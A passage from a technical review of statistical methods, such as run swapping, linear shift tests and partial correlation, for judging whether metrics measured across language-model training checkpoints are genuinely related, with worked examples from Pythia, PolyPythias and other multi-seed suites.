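Swapping whole runs can produce too many false positives when only some runs share their starting conditions. Suppose six runs form three pairs, and the two runs in each pair are near-copies because they share starting weights and data order. There are then in effect only three independent runs, so the real assignment has a one in six chance of being the best even if the metrics are unrelated. When it is, a test that treats the six runs as separate gives a p-value of $8/720$, or 0.011. Its false-positive rate at a nominal 5% level is therefore at least 17%. Truong avoided this error by treating the two runs from each random seed as one unit whenever permuting data. The two runs had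 the same starting weights and batches but different weight-decay settings.

### Public suites with several seeds

The original Pythia suite has one run per model size, and runs of different sizes cannot replace repeated runs because their metrics have different distributions. Ji and colleagues therefore had no second Pythia-1B run to swap with. Pairing one component with another within the same run tests a different hypothesis.

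van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this gives ten runs per size and 154 checkpoints per run. The seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. At 160 million parameters, they also released three runs that vary only the data and three that vary only the starting weights, which can help to show where a relation between runs comes from.

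*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest collection here for models with a billion parameters. The team trained models on 25 text datasets, at 14 sizes and with three seeds each, and saved more than 30,000 checkpoints. All three runs are complete only at the largest size, one billion parameters. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stop after 25% of the planned compute.

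With three runs, the p-value for one text collection cannot go below 1/6. An analyst can remove this limitation by swapping runs within each of the 25 collections and adding up the statistics, which gives $6^{25}$ assignments. The result then describes the relation across all 25 collections together, and a few of them could account for most of that relation.

| Suite | Model sizes | Runs available for swapping | Checkpoints per run |
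|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 10 per size | 154 |
| GPT-2 replications | about 120M and 350M | 5 per size | about 600 |
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base | 5 | 28 |
| DataDecide, largest size | 1B | 3 per text collection | varies |

The rows for GPT-2 and MultiBERTs (repeated runs of the older language model BERT) follow the survey of earlier suites by van der Wal and colleagues. They also mention ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model whose checkpoints are not public.

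Some released runs have faults. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) excludes one of the five seeds of the larger GPT-2 model because of a known problem. In PolyPythias, the loss spiked in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. If two metrics both react to these spikes but are otherwise unrelated, the test can give a p-value of about 0.01, because only one assignment in 90 keeps both spikes matched. Repeating the test without those two runs still leaves 40,320 assignments.

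Apart from these two runs, van der Wal and colleagues found very similar training dynamics across seeds. In their analysis of weight statistics at 160 million parameters, one phase change came at step 2,000 in every run and the next came near step 18,000, with a standard deviation of only 800 steps. This regularity limits run swapping, which can detect a relation only through differences between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly note that early changes may be too consistent across seeds to reveal a connection between these phases and the formation of circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. Researchers may need to intervene in training to find one.

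### The cost of another run

A common estimate of training compute, which Magnusson and colleagues also use, is six operations per parameter per token. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so one run takes about $7\times10^{20}$ operations at 410 million parameters and $1.8\times10^{21}$ at one billion. One 12-billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 12 runs at one billion or 29 at 410 million. Storage is a smaller obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, ten 410-million-parameter runs with 154 checkpoints each would take up about 1.3 terabytes in total.

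Extra runs provide information that extra measurements within one run cannot. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) splits the uncertainty in comparing two training methods into variation between runs and noise from a finite test set. A larger test set reduces only the noise, so once the noise is small, precision depends only on the number of runs. Adding checkpoints does not reduce the variation between runs either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies models trained on random rewards, averages over checkpoints within each seed before comparing seeds, because checkpoints from the same seed are not independent observations.

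The gain can be large even with a few runs. Suppose the deviations from the common curve are AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.95. In one run of 154 checkpoints, the correlation between unrelated deviations has a standard deviation of 0.30 to 0.36, so a true correlation of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging the correlation over five runs reduces the standard deviation to between 0.13 and 0.16, and the test would usually detect a true correlation of that size.

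Researchers who lack the compute for five full runs can use a smaller model if they assume that the relation also holds at the larger size. If the claim concerns only early training, they can stop each extra run early, as Magnusson and colleagues did. Four extra runs that stop after 25% of training use as much compute as one full run and bring the total to five.

### Randomising one of the series

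A researcher who controls one of the series can get a valid test from a single run, using what Harris calls the *pseudosession method*. The researcher generates $y$ at random from a known distribution, records $x$, and computes their association. They then draw many new versions of $y$ from the same distribution and compute the association of each with the original $x$. If $y$ has no effect on $x$, the real $y$ is one more draw from that distribution, so the usual formula $(1+b)/(1+m)$ gives a valid p-value, whatever trend or autocorrelation $x$ has.

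In neuroscience, $y$ might be a random schedule that determines which of two actions earns a reward. In training, it can be a schedule of interventions. For example, a researcher could divide a run into 20 equal periods and choose 10 at random to begin with a short increase in weight decay. The statistic could be how much more a metric changes over the next 1,000 steps in these periods than in the others. The 184,756 possible schedules are enough for a Bonferroni correction across 144 components.

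Suppose the metric rises quickly at first and then levels off. If most of the interventions happen to fall early in training, they will seem to increase the metric. The redrawn schedules include early clusters just as often, so the false-positive rate stays at 5%. But the trend adds noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The researcher can reduce this noise by pairing neighbouring periods and tossing a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the intervention. This leaves only 1,024 possible schedules, too few to correct for 144 tests.

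The test requires the researcher to draw the schedule without looking at the run. If the researcher raised weight decay whenever the loss spiked, for example, the schedule would depend on the metrics, and random redraws would not reproduce how it was chosen. The redrawn schedules must also follow any rule used for the original, such as a minimum gap between interventions.

Harris describes randomizing the intervention schedule as the only one of these methods that can show causation. Run swapping can reveal that two metrics are dependent, but a third factor may affect both. A random schedule shares no cause with the metric, so a relation between them means that the intervention affected the metric. This doesn't show that one metric affects another. For example, if extra weight decay changes both the size of the weights and the accuracy, it may have changed the accuracy by some route other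 than the size of the weights.

Truong used a more controlled intervention, continuing training from each of 114 checkpoints in three pairs. Both continuations in a pair used the same batches, but one had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps, so any difference between them is an effect of that change. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in this effect after 500 steps and 53% after 2,000 steps, and differences between repeats accounted for the rest. The 684 continuations required at least as many training steps as 45 full runs, which is practical for a one-layer transformer but not for Pythia-1B. A random schedule within one run needs almost no extra compute, but it changes the run under study.

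The data order in every published Pythia run is already randomised, so an analyst could test whether a metric responds to a particular kind of text by comparing the real order with newly shuffled ones, without training another model. However, each interval of 1,000 steps contains about a million sequences. If 1% of all sequences are of the kind in question, their share varies by only about 0.01 percentage points between intervals. The metric would have to be extremely sensitive for the test to detect a response, so a deliberate intervention is usually more informative.

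## Are checkpoint series stationary enough for single-run tests?

Run swapping needs several runs, but developers usually train a large model only once. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (2022) calls this the "n-of-one problem" and compares it to asking whether diabetes and vision loss are related after examining a single patient. Block, shift and phase methods need only one run, but they assume that at least one of the two series is stationary, and a metric that improves throughout training is not. Defenders of these methods reply that the series is close enough to stationary late in training, or that its residuals are once the trend is removed.

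Yuan and Shou use the first argument in one of their examples. To test whether a fish's speed depends on its direction, they used only the first five minutes of a video because that stretch looked roughly stationary, although they thought the speeds were probably not stationary overall. They also describe a way to handle a known trend, discussed below.

### Using only the late part of a run

Whether the late part of a run is stationary enough depends on how noisy the metric is. Suppose two unrelated metrics both follow the learning curve $1-e^{-5u}$, where $u$ runs from 0 to 1 over training, and white noise contributes half of each metric's variance. The shared curve then produces a correlation of about 0.5 over the whole run. Dropping the first half works well here because the curve has nearly levelled off by the second half, where it accounts for less than 1% of the variance and produces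 a correlation of less than 0.01.

But if the noise has a standard deviation of only 2% of the curve's, as it might for a loss averaged over a large test set, the curve still accounts for about 95% of the variance in the second half. The metric looks flat next to its early values, but the correlation doesn't depend on them.

The linear shift test happens to be safe for this curve. Equal-length segments of an exponential curve have the same shape and differ only in height, and earlier segments of $y$ are larger relative to the noise. The correlation therefore tends to be higher at offsets that use earlier values of $y$, which puts the real alignment near the middle of the ranking.

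Dropping the first half of 154 evenly spaced checkpoints also leaves 77, so a linear shift test with a maximum shift of 19 compares segments of only 39 checkpoints. The result then describes only late training, when most of the learning is over.

### Harris's simulated neurons

Harris used the ten simulated neurons from the prewhitening example to compare ten methods. Over the 200 trials, each firing rate made two smooth steps on average, plus a little slowly varying "pink" noise. Harris used linear regression to predict one of two behavioural variables from the neurons. One switched between 0 and 1 every 50 to 70 trials, and the other drifted in the same way as the firing rates. Neither variable was related to the neurons. Harris repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

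| Method | False positives, switching variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F-test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Forecasting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test, approximate version | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Linear shift test, conservative version | 2.7% | 2.9% |

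Cross-validation means fitting the regression on some trials and checking its predictions on the rest. Harris counted a false positive whenever the regression on the neurons predicted better than a baseline that ignored them, so these three rows have no nominal 5% level to compare with. They are still a warning for anyone who predicts one training metric from another and reports the accuracy on held-out checkpoints, because a checkpoint held out at random usually lies between two that were used to fit the regression.

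Harris shows the p-values for circular shifts, phase randomisation and first-order autoregression as histograms, without exact false-positive rates. Harris reports that circular shifts and phase randomisation inflated false positives much more than the linear shift test did. Shuffling wavelet coefficients, a method related to phase randomisation, produced fewer false positives than phase randomisation but still substantially more than linear shifting. Harris's summary gives a rate of "up to 100%" for a group of methods that includes cross-validation, which reached 100%, so the figure doesn't show the rates for the other methods.

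The linear shift test also had good power. When Harris added a small, randomly weighted copy of the behavioural variable to each neuron, the conservative version detected the relation in every simulation with the switching variable and in 89% of those with the drifting one.

These series resemble training metrics: they are about the same length and have plateaus separated by fairly quick transitions. But a simulated neuron is as likely to step up as down, and can do so at any time, so its firing rate is close to stationary even though each individual history drifts. Training loss, by contrast, falls in every run. Harris's results are therefore good evidence that circular shifts and phase randomisation can fail even without a shared trend. They are much weaker evidence on whether the linear shift test works for training curves, because the simulated neurons nearly satisfy its stationarity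 assumption.

Harris tested one clear violation of stationarity by shifting the switching variable, which always starts at 0, instead of the neurons. This still gave only 1.9% false positives. But the neurons had no tendency to change at any particular trial, so nothing in their activity could line up with the fixed start.

### Stationary changes instead of stationary levels

Yuan and Shou tested a wider range of series. They simulated independent pairs from ten systems, including autoregressive series, noisy cycles and chaotic population models, and ran 15,000 trials of each. They measured association by the absolute correlation and by an estimate of mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations.

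Eight of the systems are stationary or very probably so. In these, the linear shift test never exceeded 5% false positives, as its proof guarantees. Every other method exceeded 5% in at least one of them: IAAFT surrogates, the stationary bootstrap, circular shifts, the approximate linear shift test, a t-test adjusted for autocorrelation, and "twin" surrogates, which jump between moments with similar recent histories. Stationarity is therefore not enough to keep these methods' false positives within 5%. Some of the systems were designed to be difficult, so the results don't show how often the methods fail in practice.

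The false positive rate also depended on whether the series was trimmed so that its ends matched. Yuan reports that, for a model of a neuron's voltage tested with mutual information, circular shifts gave 5% false positives with trimming and 41% without.

The other two systems are more like training. One is a random walk, and the other is an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.7 plus a straight upward trend that accounts for about 65% of its variance. Neither is stationary, yet the linear shift test had a low false-positive rate in both.

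Both results follow from the earlier argument about straight trends. Adding a constant to $y$ changes neither measure of association, so only the differences between consecutive values matter. The test's guarantee holds if those differences are stationary, as they are for random walks as well as straight trends.

A researcher who uses the linear shift test with an ordinary correlation can therefore ask the easier question of whether the *changes* in one of the metrics are stationary. They may be if the metric wanders or climbs steadily, but they are not if it improves quickly at first and slowly later, or if it always jumps at the same step.

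### The choice of statistic

*Subtle methodological variations substantially impact correlation test results in ecological time series* (2025) shows that a test's error rate also depends on its statistic. The study simulated two competing species and combined five measures of association with six ways of making surrogates. To measure false positives, it paired one species from one simulation with the other species from a separate simulation, 1,000 times for each combination.

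The simulations ran for 3,000 steps before recording began so that the populations could settle, which is like using only the late part of training. Free shuffling and the block bootstrap still had false-positive rates of 10% or more with most of the statistics.

The most powerful statistic also depended on the type of surrogate. In one model, mutual information had more power than a measure of local similarity with time-shifted surrogates, but less with twin or phase-randomised surrogates.

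In some cases, the false-positive rate depended on which series the surrogates replaced. One of the statistics, cross-map skill, measures how well the history of one series reconstructs the other, and researchers use it to infer which is the cause. Its false-positive rate was above 20% with twin surrogates of the supposed effect and below 8% with surrogates of the supposed cause.

Choosing the delay was another source of error. If an analyst finds the delay that gives the real pair its highest correlation and then uses that delay for every surrogate, most combinations produce too many false positives. Searching for the best delay separately in each surrogate largely fixes this, because the real pair and the surrogates then go through the same search.

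The study's reviewers pointed out that it covers only two-species systems and includes no real data. Its exact rates probably don't carry over to neural networks. But training studies also require choosing which series to shift and how to set the delay, and many researchers report a p-value without stating these choices.

### Metrics that jump at the same step

Suppose again that two metrics, each with 154 checkpoints, both jump halfway through training in every run. Apart from this fixed jump, the metrics are independent white noise, so their histories are independent.

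Now apply the linear shift test with a maximum shift of 19. The central segment of $x$ has 116 checkpoints, with 58 on each side of the jump. If $y$ is offset by $s$ checkpoints and the noise is negligible, the correlation is

$$r_s=\sqrt{\frac{58-|s|}{58+|s|}}.$$

This value is 1 when the series are aligned, 0.98 at an offset of one checkpoint and 0.71 at an offset of 19, and the real alignment always ranks first.

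Noise can hide the difference between neighbouring offsets only if the jump is small. By a rough calculation, the test rejects independence about 98% of the time when the jump is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and more than half the time when it is five times, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

Yuan simulated a similar case with 400 values. One series had a higher level between steps 151 and 250 in every simulation. The other had occasional spikes, which were five times as common during the same period. The noise in the two series was independent, but the linear shift test rejected more than 5% of the time. The test no longer rejected too often when Yuan removed the known change in level from the first series before shifting it.

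Yuan also tested a refinement that removes the trend, shifts what is left, and puts the trend back in its original place. Every shifted series then has the jump where the real one has it, so the jump can't make the real alignment stand out from the shifted ones. This version had more power than simple detrending when both series were nonstationary, and less when only one was.

Both corrections assume that the analyst knows the trend. With only one run, it is hard to separate the part of a curve that would appear in every run from the part particular to this one. This is the main weakness of the argument that detrended residuals are stationary enough. The analyst may remove too little and leave some of the shared trend in the residuals, or remove so much that they lose the relation they were looking for.

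A second run solves this more directly. Split each metric into a common course and a deviation, as for run swapping, so that $x_1=f+a_1$ and $y_1=g+b_1$. Subtracting run 2 from run 1 gives

$$x_1-x_2=a_1-a_2,\qquad y_1-y_2=b_1-b_2.$$

Subtracting one run from the other cancels the common courses, whatever their shape. If the deviations are stationary, the analyst can apply the linear shift test to the two metrics' differences. If the deviations of the two metrics have a correlation of 0.5 within each run, the differences also have an expected correlation of 0.5, so the subtraction doesn't weaken the relation. Two runs are enough for this test, but too few for run swapping, which could give a p-value no lower than 0.5.

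Subtracting one run from another removes a jump less completely when the jump comes at slightly different times in the two runs. In PolyPythias, the timing of one phase change varied between runs with a standard deviation of 800 steps, which is nearly one checkpoint interval. The difference between two such runs often contains a short spike near the jump, and a series with a spike that always appears in the same part of training is not stationary.

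### How strong a relation one run can reveal

Even if a series is stationary, a single run may contain too little information. In the example with two unrelated AR(1) series, each with a coefficient of 0.95 and 154 checkpoints, the standard deviation of the correlation was 0.36 by the large-sample approximation and 0.30 by the fuller calculation. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs a threshold of about 0.7 by the approximation or 0.6 by the fuller calculation. Rearranging the checkpoints can't avoid the need for such a high threshold, because unrelated pairs do produce correlations that large. A valid test would need extra information about the series to use a lower threshold for the same correlation.

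The median correlation of 0.59 that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B would be borderline at best if their metrics behaved like this. The test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 20% to 40% of the time. Using only the second half of the run would cut the effective sample size from 8 to 4 and raise the threshold to nearly 0.9.

Saving checkpoints more often barely increases the effective sample size. Continuous saving would raise it from 7.89 to 7.90, and keeping only every fifth checkpoint would lower it to about 7.7. A researcher with a fixed budget would therefore do better to measure 31 checkpoints in each of five runs than 154 in one.

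More checkpoints help in only two cases. They help average out measurement noise, such as the noise from a small test set. They can also help after prewhitening, because each new checkpoint of a true AR(1) series adds some fresh noise, which a test can compare between the two metrics. This extra information allows a lower threshold, but only if the AR(1) model is accurate over very short intervals.

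Published power figures can look more encouraging than the example above. Many of Yuan's power simulations used autoregressive series of 400 values with coefficients of 0.4. Two independent series of this kind have an effective sample size of about 290, compared with 8 in the example.

Regular cycles cause a different problem. Suppose a learning-rate schedule makes two metrics rise and fall together every ten checkpoints. Shifting one metric by ten checkpoints matches the peaks as well as the real alignment does, so the linear shift test can't reach significance at the 5% level. Yuan and Shou show that for perfectly periodic series, the same is true of any non-random test that makes the same assumptions. An analyst who assumes only stationarity can't distinguish two cycles that line up by chance from two that are linked.

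### Checks before trusting a single-run test

No test can establish that a series is stationary. The most common check, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, has the null hypothesis that the series behaves like a random walk. Yuan and Shou used it to exclude some bacterial species from an analysis but warn that a series can pass and still be nonstationary in other ways, such as when its parameters change over time. A plot of the changes between checkpoints is at least as informative. If the changes are mostly positive early in the run, or much larger in the first third than in the last, the series isn't stationary enough for a shift test.

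Other runs, even of a smaller model, give the best evidence of whether a bend or jump is random. If it appears at the same step in several runs, it is part of their shared trend, even if it looks random in any one of them.

Harris recommends checking how often a method rejects independence in synthetic data that contain no real association. This check could be applied to checkpoint series.

1. Estimate the smooth course of each metric, including any jumps, and fit a model to the remaining fluctuations of each metric separately.
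2. Simulate 1,000 pairs of metrics that keep these courses but have independent fluctuations.
3. Run the whole analysis on every pair, including any smoothing, detrending or search for the best delay.
4. Count how many pairs come out significant at the 5% level.

A perfectly calibrated test would give about 50 significant pairs. *Subtle methodological variations* accepts up to 62, because chance alone would rarely produce more. The simulation must include the jumps and bends, because a test can easily pass on two plain AR(1) series and still fail on the real metrics.

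Checking a test on real data avoids having to choose a statistical model. The ten PolyPythias runs at each size give 90 pairings of one metric with the other metric from a different run. If the runs are independent, the paired series are related only through the course that all runs share, so a valid test should reject independence in about 5% of the pairs, or four or five. The pairs overlap, so the count is only a rough guide, but 30 rejections would clearly show that the test is detecting the shared course. A researcher with only one run of a larger model could try this on the smaller models first, provided that the metrics behave similarly at both sizes.

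## Is a shared training trend a confound or part of the finding?

A test that detects the shared course of training gives a false positive only if the researcher was looking for something else.

When researchers want to know when a capability forms, and two metrics always change direction at the same point in training, that shared timing is the finding, and subtracting the shared trend removes it. Subtracting a curved trend roughly halved the correlation in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, but someone who only wants a signal that overfitting has begun has no reason to subtract it.

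Other researchers claim that a metric reflects one particular capability. Many metrics rise or fall as a model learns, so a shared trend is a confound for this claim.

Ji and colleagues hope that geometric measurements will signal "when and where a mechanism forms". Their results for Pythia-1B are more convincing about when than about where.

### What a claim about timing has to beat

If two metrics turn at step 2,000 in every run, the step number predicts each turn as well as the other metric does. Testing a claim about timing therefore requires runs in which the timing varies. The analyst can record the step at which each metric turns in each run and correlate the two lists of steps. With ten independent runs, the correlation must exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

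New seeds may not vary the timing enough, because phase changes in PolyPythias came at nearly the same step in every run. Varying the learning rate or the dataset would spread the phase changes out more. Both metrics may then follow the speed of learning, but that doesn't undermine a claim about timing, because a metric can be a good signal without causing anything.

It does raise the question of whether a cheaper metric would work as well. Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, trained 15 small image classifiers, using five seeds with each of three kinds of labels: correct, random, or reshuffled every epoch. A classifier then had to identify the kind of labels from measurements in the first five epochs. It was right 60.0% of the time with topological metrics of the weights, 66.7% with conventional ones such as the loss and gradient size, and 60.0%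 with both. Chance is 33%, so the topological metrics did contain information, but there was no sign that they added any. (The difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is one model.)

One of Ji and colleagues' metrics tracks a feature better than the loss does. They repeatedly moved a component's weights, mostly at random, and averaged the rise in loss. They compared this response with the accuracy of a probe, a linear readout that estimates from the model's activations how far back the last unmatched bracket is. The median correlation over the run was 0.75, compared with −0.37 for the loss, but for changes between adjacent checkpoints it was only 0.05. The response therefore indicates roughly which part of training the feature forms in, but not which 1,000-step interval. All 144 components share the same probe series, so the median does not summarise 144 independent tests.

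### Fisher trace and ablation effect in 144 components

Ji and colleagues correlated Fisher trace (how sensitive the predictions are to a component's parameters) with ablation effect (how much the predictions change without the component's output). In their main comparison, the median correlation was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for loss, weight scale and training step. When they correlated changes between adjacent checkpoints, with the same adjustment, the median was 0.51 and the correlation was positive for 97% of components.

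Resampling the run in blocks of 16 checkpoints gave a 95% interval for the correlation between changes that was entirely above zero for 88% of components.

This bootstrap interval could not have revealed a shared trend, because the bootstrap keeps both metrics of a component together. If something at step 60,000 raises every Fisher trace and every ablation effect, each resample that includes the block containing that step also includes the joint rise. A trend that all components follow can be as stable over the run as a link between the two metrics within one component, so changing the block length or drawing more resamples won't distinguish them.

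Repeating the measurements on new bracket strings doesn't remove the shared trend either, because both sets of strings were measured at the same checkpoints. For a panel of 33 components, the median correlation between changes was 0.55 on both sets.

There was already a hint that the association was general, because its median was 0.56 in the 26 components that carry out bracket matching and 0.49 in the other 118. An association specific to bracket matching should be much stronger in those 26.

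### Pairing a component with the wrong partner

*Mismatched-component pairing* keeps the checkpoints aligned and changes the component. Ji and colleagues correlated changes in each component's Fisher trace with changes in the median ablation effect across all components, and then with changes in the ablation effect of another component chosen at random.

They did the same for two more geometric metrics. The *gain Fisher* measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the size of the component's output. The other estimates how many directions in the component's parameter space appreciably affect the predictions.

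| Geometric metric | Own ablation effect | Median ablation effect | Random other component | Components whose own pairing beats the median mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 82% |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Count of directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 83% |

The fairer baseline for the 0.51 is 0.26, the correlation with one other component, because one other component is about as noisy as the component itself. The median over 144 components is less noisy because it cancels most of their individual fluctuations, and a less noisy series correlates more strongly with anything that follows the same course. The median's correlation of 0.50 therefore doesn't rule out a specific link between the Fisher trace and its own component. If the Fisher trace followed only the common course, its correlation with its own component's ablation effect should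 also be about 0.26. By this rough estimate, about half of the 0.51 is specific to the component.

The 0.50 is still informative because it means that a component's Fisher trace tracks the model-wide trend in the ablation effect about as well as it tracks that component's own ablation effect.

Ji and colleagues give no p-values for these comparisons, but an analyst could turn them into a permutation test by reassigning the 144 ablation series among the components and recomputing the median correlation each time. The null hypothesis is that it makes no difference which ablation series is paired with which Fisher trace. Neither series has to be stationary, because every value stays at its own checkpoint.

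The test requires the components to be exchangeable, which is doubtful for the whole network. Components in the same layer may develop together, so a correct match could beat random ones because both series come from the same layer. Reassigning series only among the eight attention heads of each layer avoids this problem and still leaves 40,320 orders per layer. The 82% in the table comes from mismatches across the whole network. It would also be wrong to treat it as 118 successes in 144 coin tosses, because components of one network are not independent.

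The mislabelled checkpoint at step 116,000 contributes slightly to the shared trend. Ji and colleagues include it, so every component appears to change abruptly between it and the checkpoints on either side. Because they use ranks, these two jumps among about 145 changes can add only about 0.04 to an unadjusted correlation.

Mismatched pairing also can't show whether a link would recur in another run. Run swapping could, but attention head 4 in one run need not correspond to head 4 in a run with a different seed, because only random starting weights distinguish the heads of a layer before training. An analyst would have to match heads by what they do, using a rule that doesn't use the metrics under test. Harris describes the same problem with neurons. If each session records different neurons, the test can link behaviour to the population as a whole but not to particular neurons.

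### Where the common course comes from

Ji and colleagues' theory predicts that a component's Fisher trace and ablation effect will rise together, because both depend on how strongly the later layers respond to a disturbance in the component's output. If those layers become more responsive, both metrics tend to rise for every component that feeds into them. On this view, the shared trend is part of the finding, and removing it would discard a successful prediction.

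They checked where the changes came from by building hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints, mostly 6,000 steps apart. They took the component's own weights, the weights before it and the rest of the network each from either the earlier or the later checkpoint, giving eight combinations. By averaging the effect of switching each group, they attributed 44% of the change in the Fisher trace to the later part of the network, 35% to the earlier part and 21% to the component itself. These shares are approximate because the hybrids combine weights that never occurred together in training.

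This supports the theory but makes the Fisher trace a less reliable guide to where a mechanism forms, because most of the change in the trace comes from outside the component.

The gain Fisher looks much better, but it is almost the same measurement as the ablation effect. Both measure the response to changing the size of the output, slightly for the gain Fisher and to zero for the ablation effect. Mismatched pairing can't detect this circularity. The count of directions is less circular, but its correlation with the ablation effect is only 0.09 in the bracket-matching components, compared with 0.47 in the others.

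### Pairs of components at three block lengths

Ji and colleagues also tested whether geometry tracks interactions between components. Their geometric metric, *interaction curvature*, measures the part of the response to scaling two components' outputs together that neither output can produce alone. They compared it with the difference between the effect of removing both components and the sum of the effects of removing each one, after subtracting what a linearised version of the model would predict. They used 43 pairs from the bracket-matching circuit and 43 control pairs matched for component types and distance between layers.

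On four sets of bracket strings, the median correlation in levels was 0.44 to 0.56 for circuit pairs. Adjusting for the pair's Fisher information, loss and training step reduced it to 0.14 to 0.18, compared with about 0.05 for the control pairs. The circuit pairs' median correlation in adjusted changes was 0.07 to 0.10.

With blocks of 8, 16 and 32 checkpoints, the 95% intervals for the circuit pairs stayed above zero on all four sets. The lowest lower limit was 0.030 for adjusted levels and 0.009 for adjusted changes. This agreement suggests the result does not depend on block length, although there are very few blocks of 32. It is not evidence against a shared training trend, for the reason given earlier.

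The control pairs are better evidence, because they went through the same training and show about a third of the adjusted association. But 28 of the 43 circuit pairs are two first-layer heads, so the median mostly describes one group of eight heads. A further check would pair the curvature of one circuit pair with the ablation effect of another.

### Adjusting for a third series

A *partial correlation* is the correlation that remains between $x$ and $y$ after adjusting for a third series $z$. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) describes the usual procedure, which is to regress $x$ and $y$ on $z$ and correlate the residuals. With a single $z$, the result is

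$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Ji and colleagues adjust for three series, but adjusting for only one could have the same effect. If a series had a correlation of 0.72 with both the Fisher trace and the ablation effect, adjusting for it would reduce the correlation between those two from 0.59 to 0.15.

The procedure removes only linear dependence on $z$, and it removes too little if $z$ is noisy. Suppose two metrics share only a trend, which accounts for half the variance of each. Their correlation is 0.5. Adjusting for the exact trend reduces it to zero, but adjusting for a measurement of the trend, half of whose variance is noise, leaves a correlation of 0.33.

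Adjustment can also create a correlation. Suppose two unrelated metrics, $x$ and $y$, each raise the loss $z$, so that $z=x+y+e$, where $x$, $y$ and the noise $e$ have equal variance. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ is zero, but after adjusting for $z$ it is −0.5. Among checkpoints with the same loss, a high value of one metric tends to go with a low value of the other.

The right adjustment therefore depends on the claim. For a claim about timing, adjusting for the loss shows whether the metric provides information beyond the loss curve. For a claim about a particular mechanism, the same adjustment may remove part of the effect, since the loss on bracket matching falls partly because the mechanism forms. The drop in the levels correlation from 0.59 to 0.15 after adjustment could mean that most of the original correlation was confounding, or that the adjustment removed some of the real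 link.

Residuals are usually still autocorrelated, so the ordinary p-value for a partial correlation is too small. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* finds little earlier research on this problem and derives a corrected null distribution. Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025), in *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing*, test conditional independence from a single realization of a nonstationary, nonlinear process. Their method fits a nonlinear regression that can change over time, which requires many observations from each part of the run. A series of 154 autocorrelated checkpoints probably has too few.

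### A partial-correlation test over repeated runs

With several runs, an analyst can adjust for a third series without assuming stationarity. Harris (2021), in *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries*, gives the full argument for the statistic $G_i$, which appeared earlier as a way to control for the loss when comparing runs. The null hypothesis is

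$$y_i=z_iw_i+e_i,$$

where $i$ is the run, $w_i$ is an unknown fixed weight that may differ between runs, and the remainder $e_i$ is independent of $x$ and $z$ in every run. As before, the projection $P_{ij}$ removes the linear effects of both $z_i$ and $z_j$ from $y_i$, and $G_i$ compares how well the rest matches $x_i$ and the other runs' $x_j$.

Under the null hypothesis, only $P_{ij}e_i$ is left. Because $P_{ij} = P_{ji}$, summing $G_i$ over all runs compares each match between $x_i$ and $P_{ij}e_i$ with a match between $x_i$ and $P_{ij}e_j$. The remainders $e_i$ and $e_j$ have the same distribution and neither depends on $x$, so the two matches are equally good on average and the expected total is zero.

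Harris illustrates this with two identical metrics. Each is the sum of the same step halfway through every run and a short pulse whose timing varies between runs.

- If $z$ is the step, the pulse is left over. It matches the $x$ from its own run best, so the test rejects.
- If $z$ is the pulse, only the step is left over. It matches the $x$ from every run equally well, so the test does not reject.
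- If $z$ is the pulse and the analyst removes only $z_i$, the test wrongly finds a negative relation. What is left of $y_i$ no longer contains anything like the pulse in $x_i$, but it can still resemble the pulse in $x_j$.

The valid test never counts a step shared by the series as evidence, so by design it treats a shared trend as a confound. That makes it the wrong test for a claim about the step itself.

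It also removes only linear effects of $z$. If two metrics both depend on the square of the loss, some of that dependence will remain and may lead to a rejection. The analyst can include the squared loss as a second column of $z$.

### Ten checkpoints and a learning-rate schedule

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, for example, the learning rate could explain most of the result. The study applied a tiny disturbance to a copy of a small language model at each of ten checkpoints and measured how far the copy diverged from the original over 200 steps. It tested whether a sensitivity score calculated at each checkpoint predicted the divergence.

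| Metric at the checkpoint | Correlation with growth of the disturbance | Correlation with final difference in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity score | 0.731 | 0.640 |
| Learning rate | 0.872 | 0.984 |
| Size of the update | 0.892 | 0.979 |

Adjusting for the other two metrics reduces the score's correlation from 0.731 to 0.692, with an overly optimistic p-value of 0.057. Adding the score to the simpler metrics lowered the error in predicting growth by 14.5%, with an interval from −3.3% to 30.7%.

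The study also compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same training step, with nearly equal learning rates and similar validation losses, which directly removes the shared training trend. In ten such pairs, the median difference in divergence between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring checkpoints was only 0.003. In the original run, the divergence was 0.960 from the most sensitive checkpoint and 0.039 from the most stable one. The pairs come from only three runs, but they suggest that the large contrast within the original run mostly reflects the stage of training.

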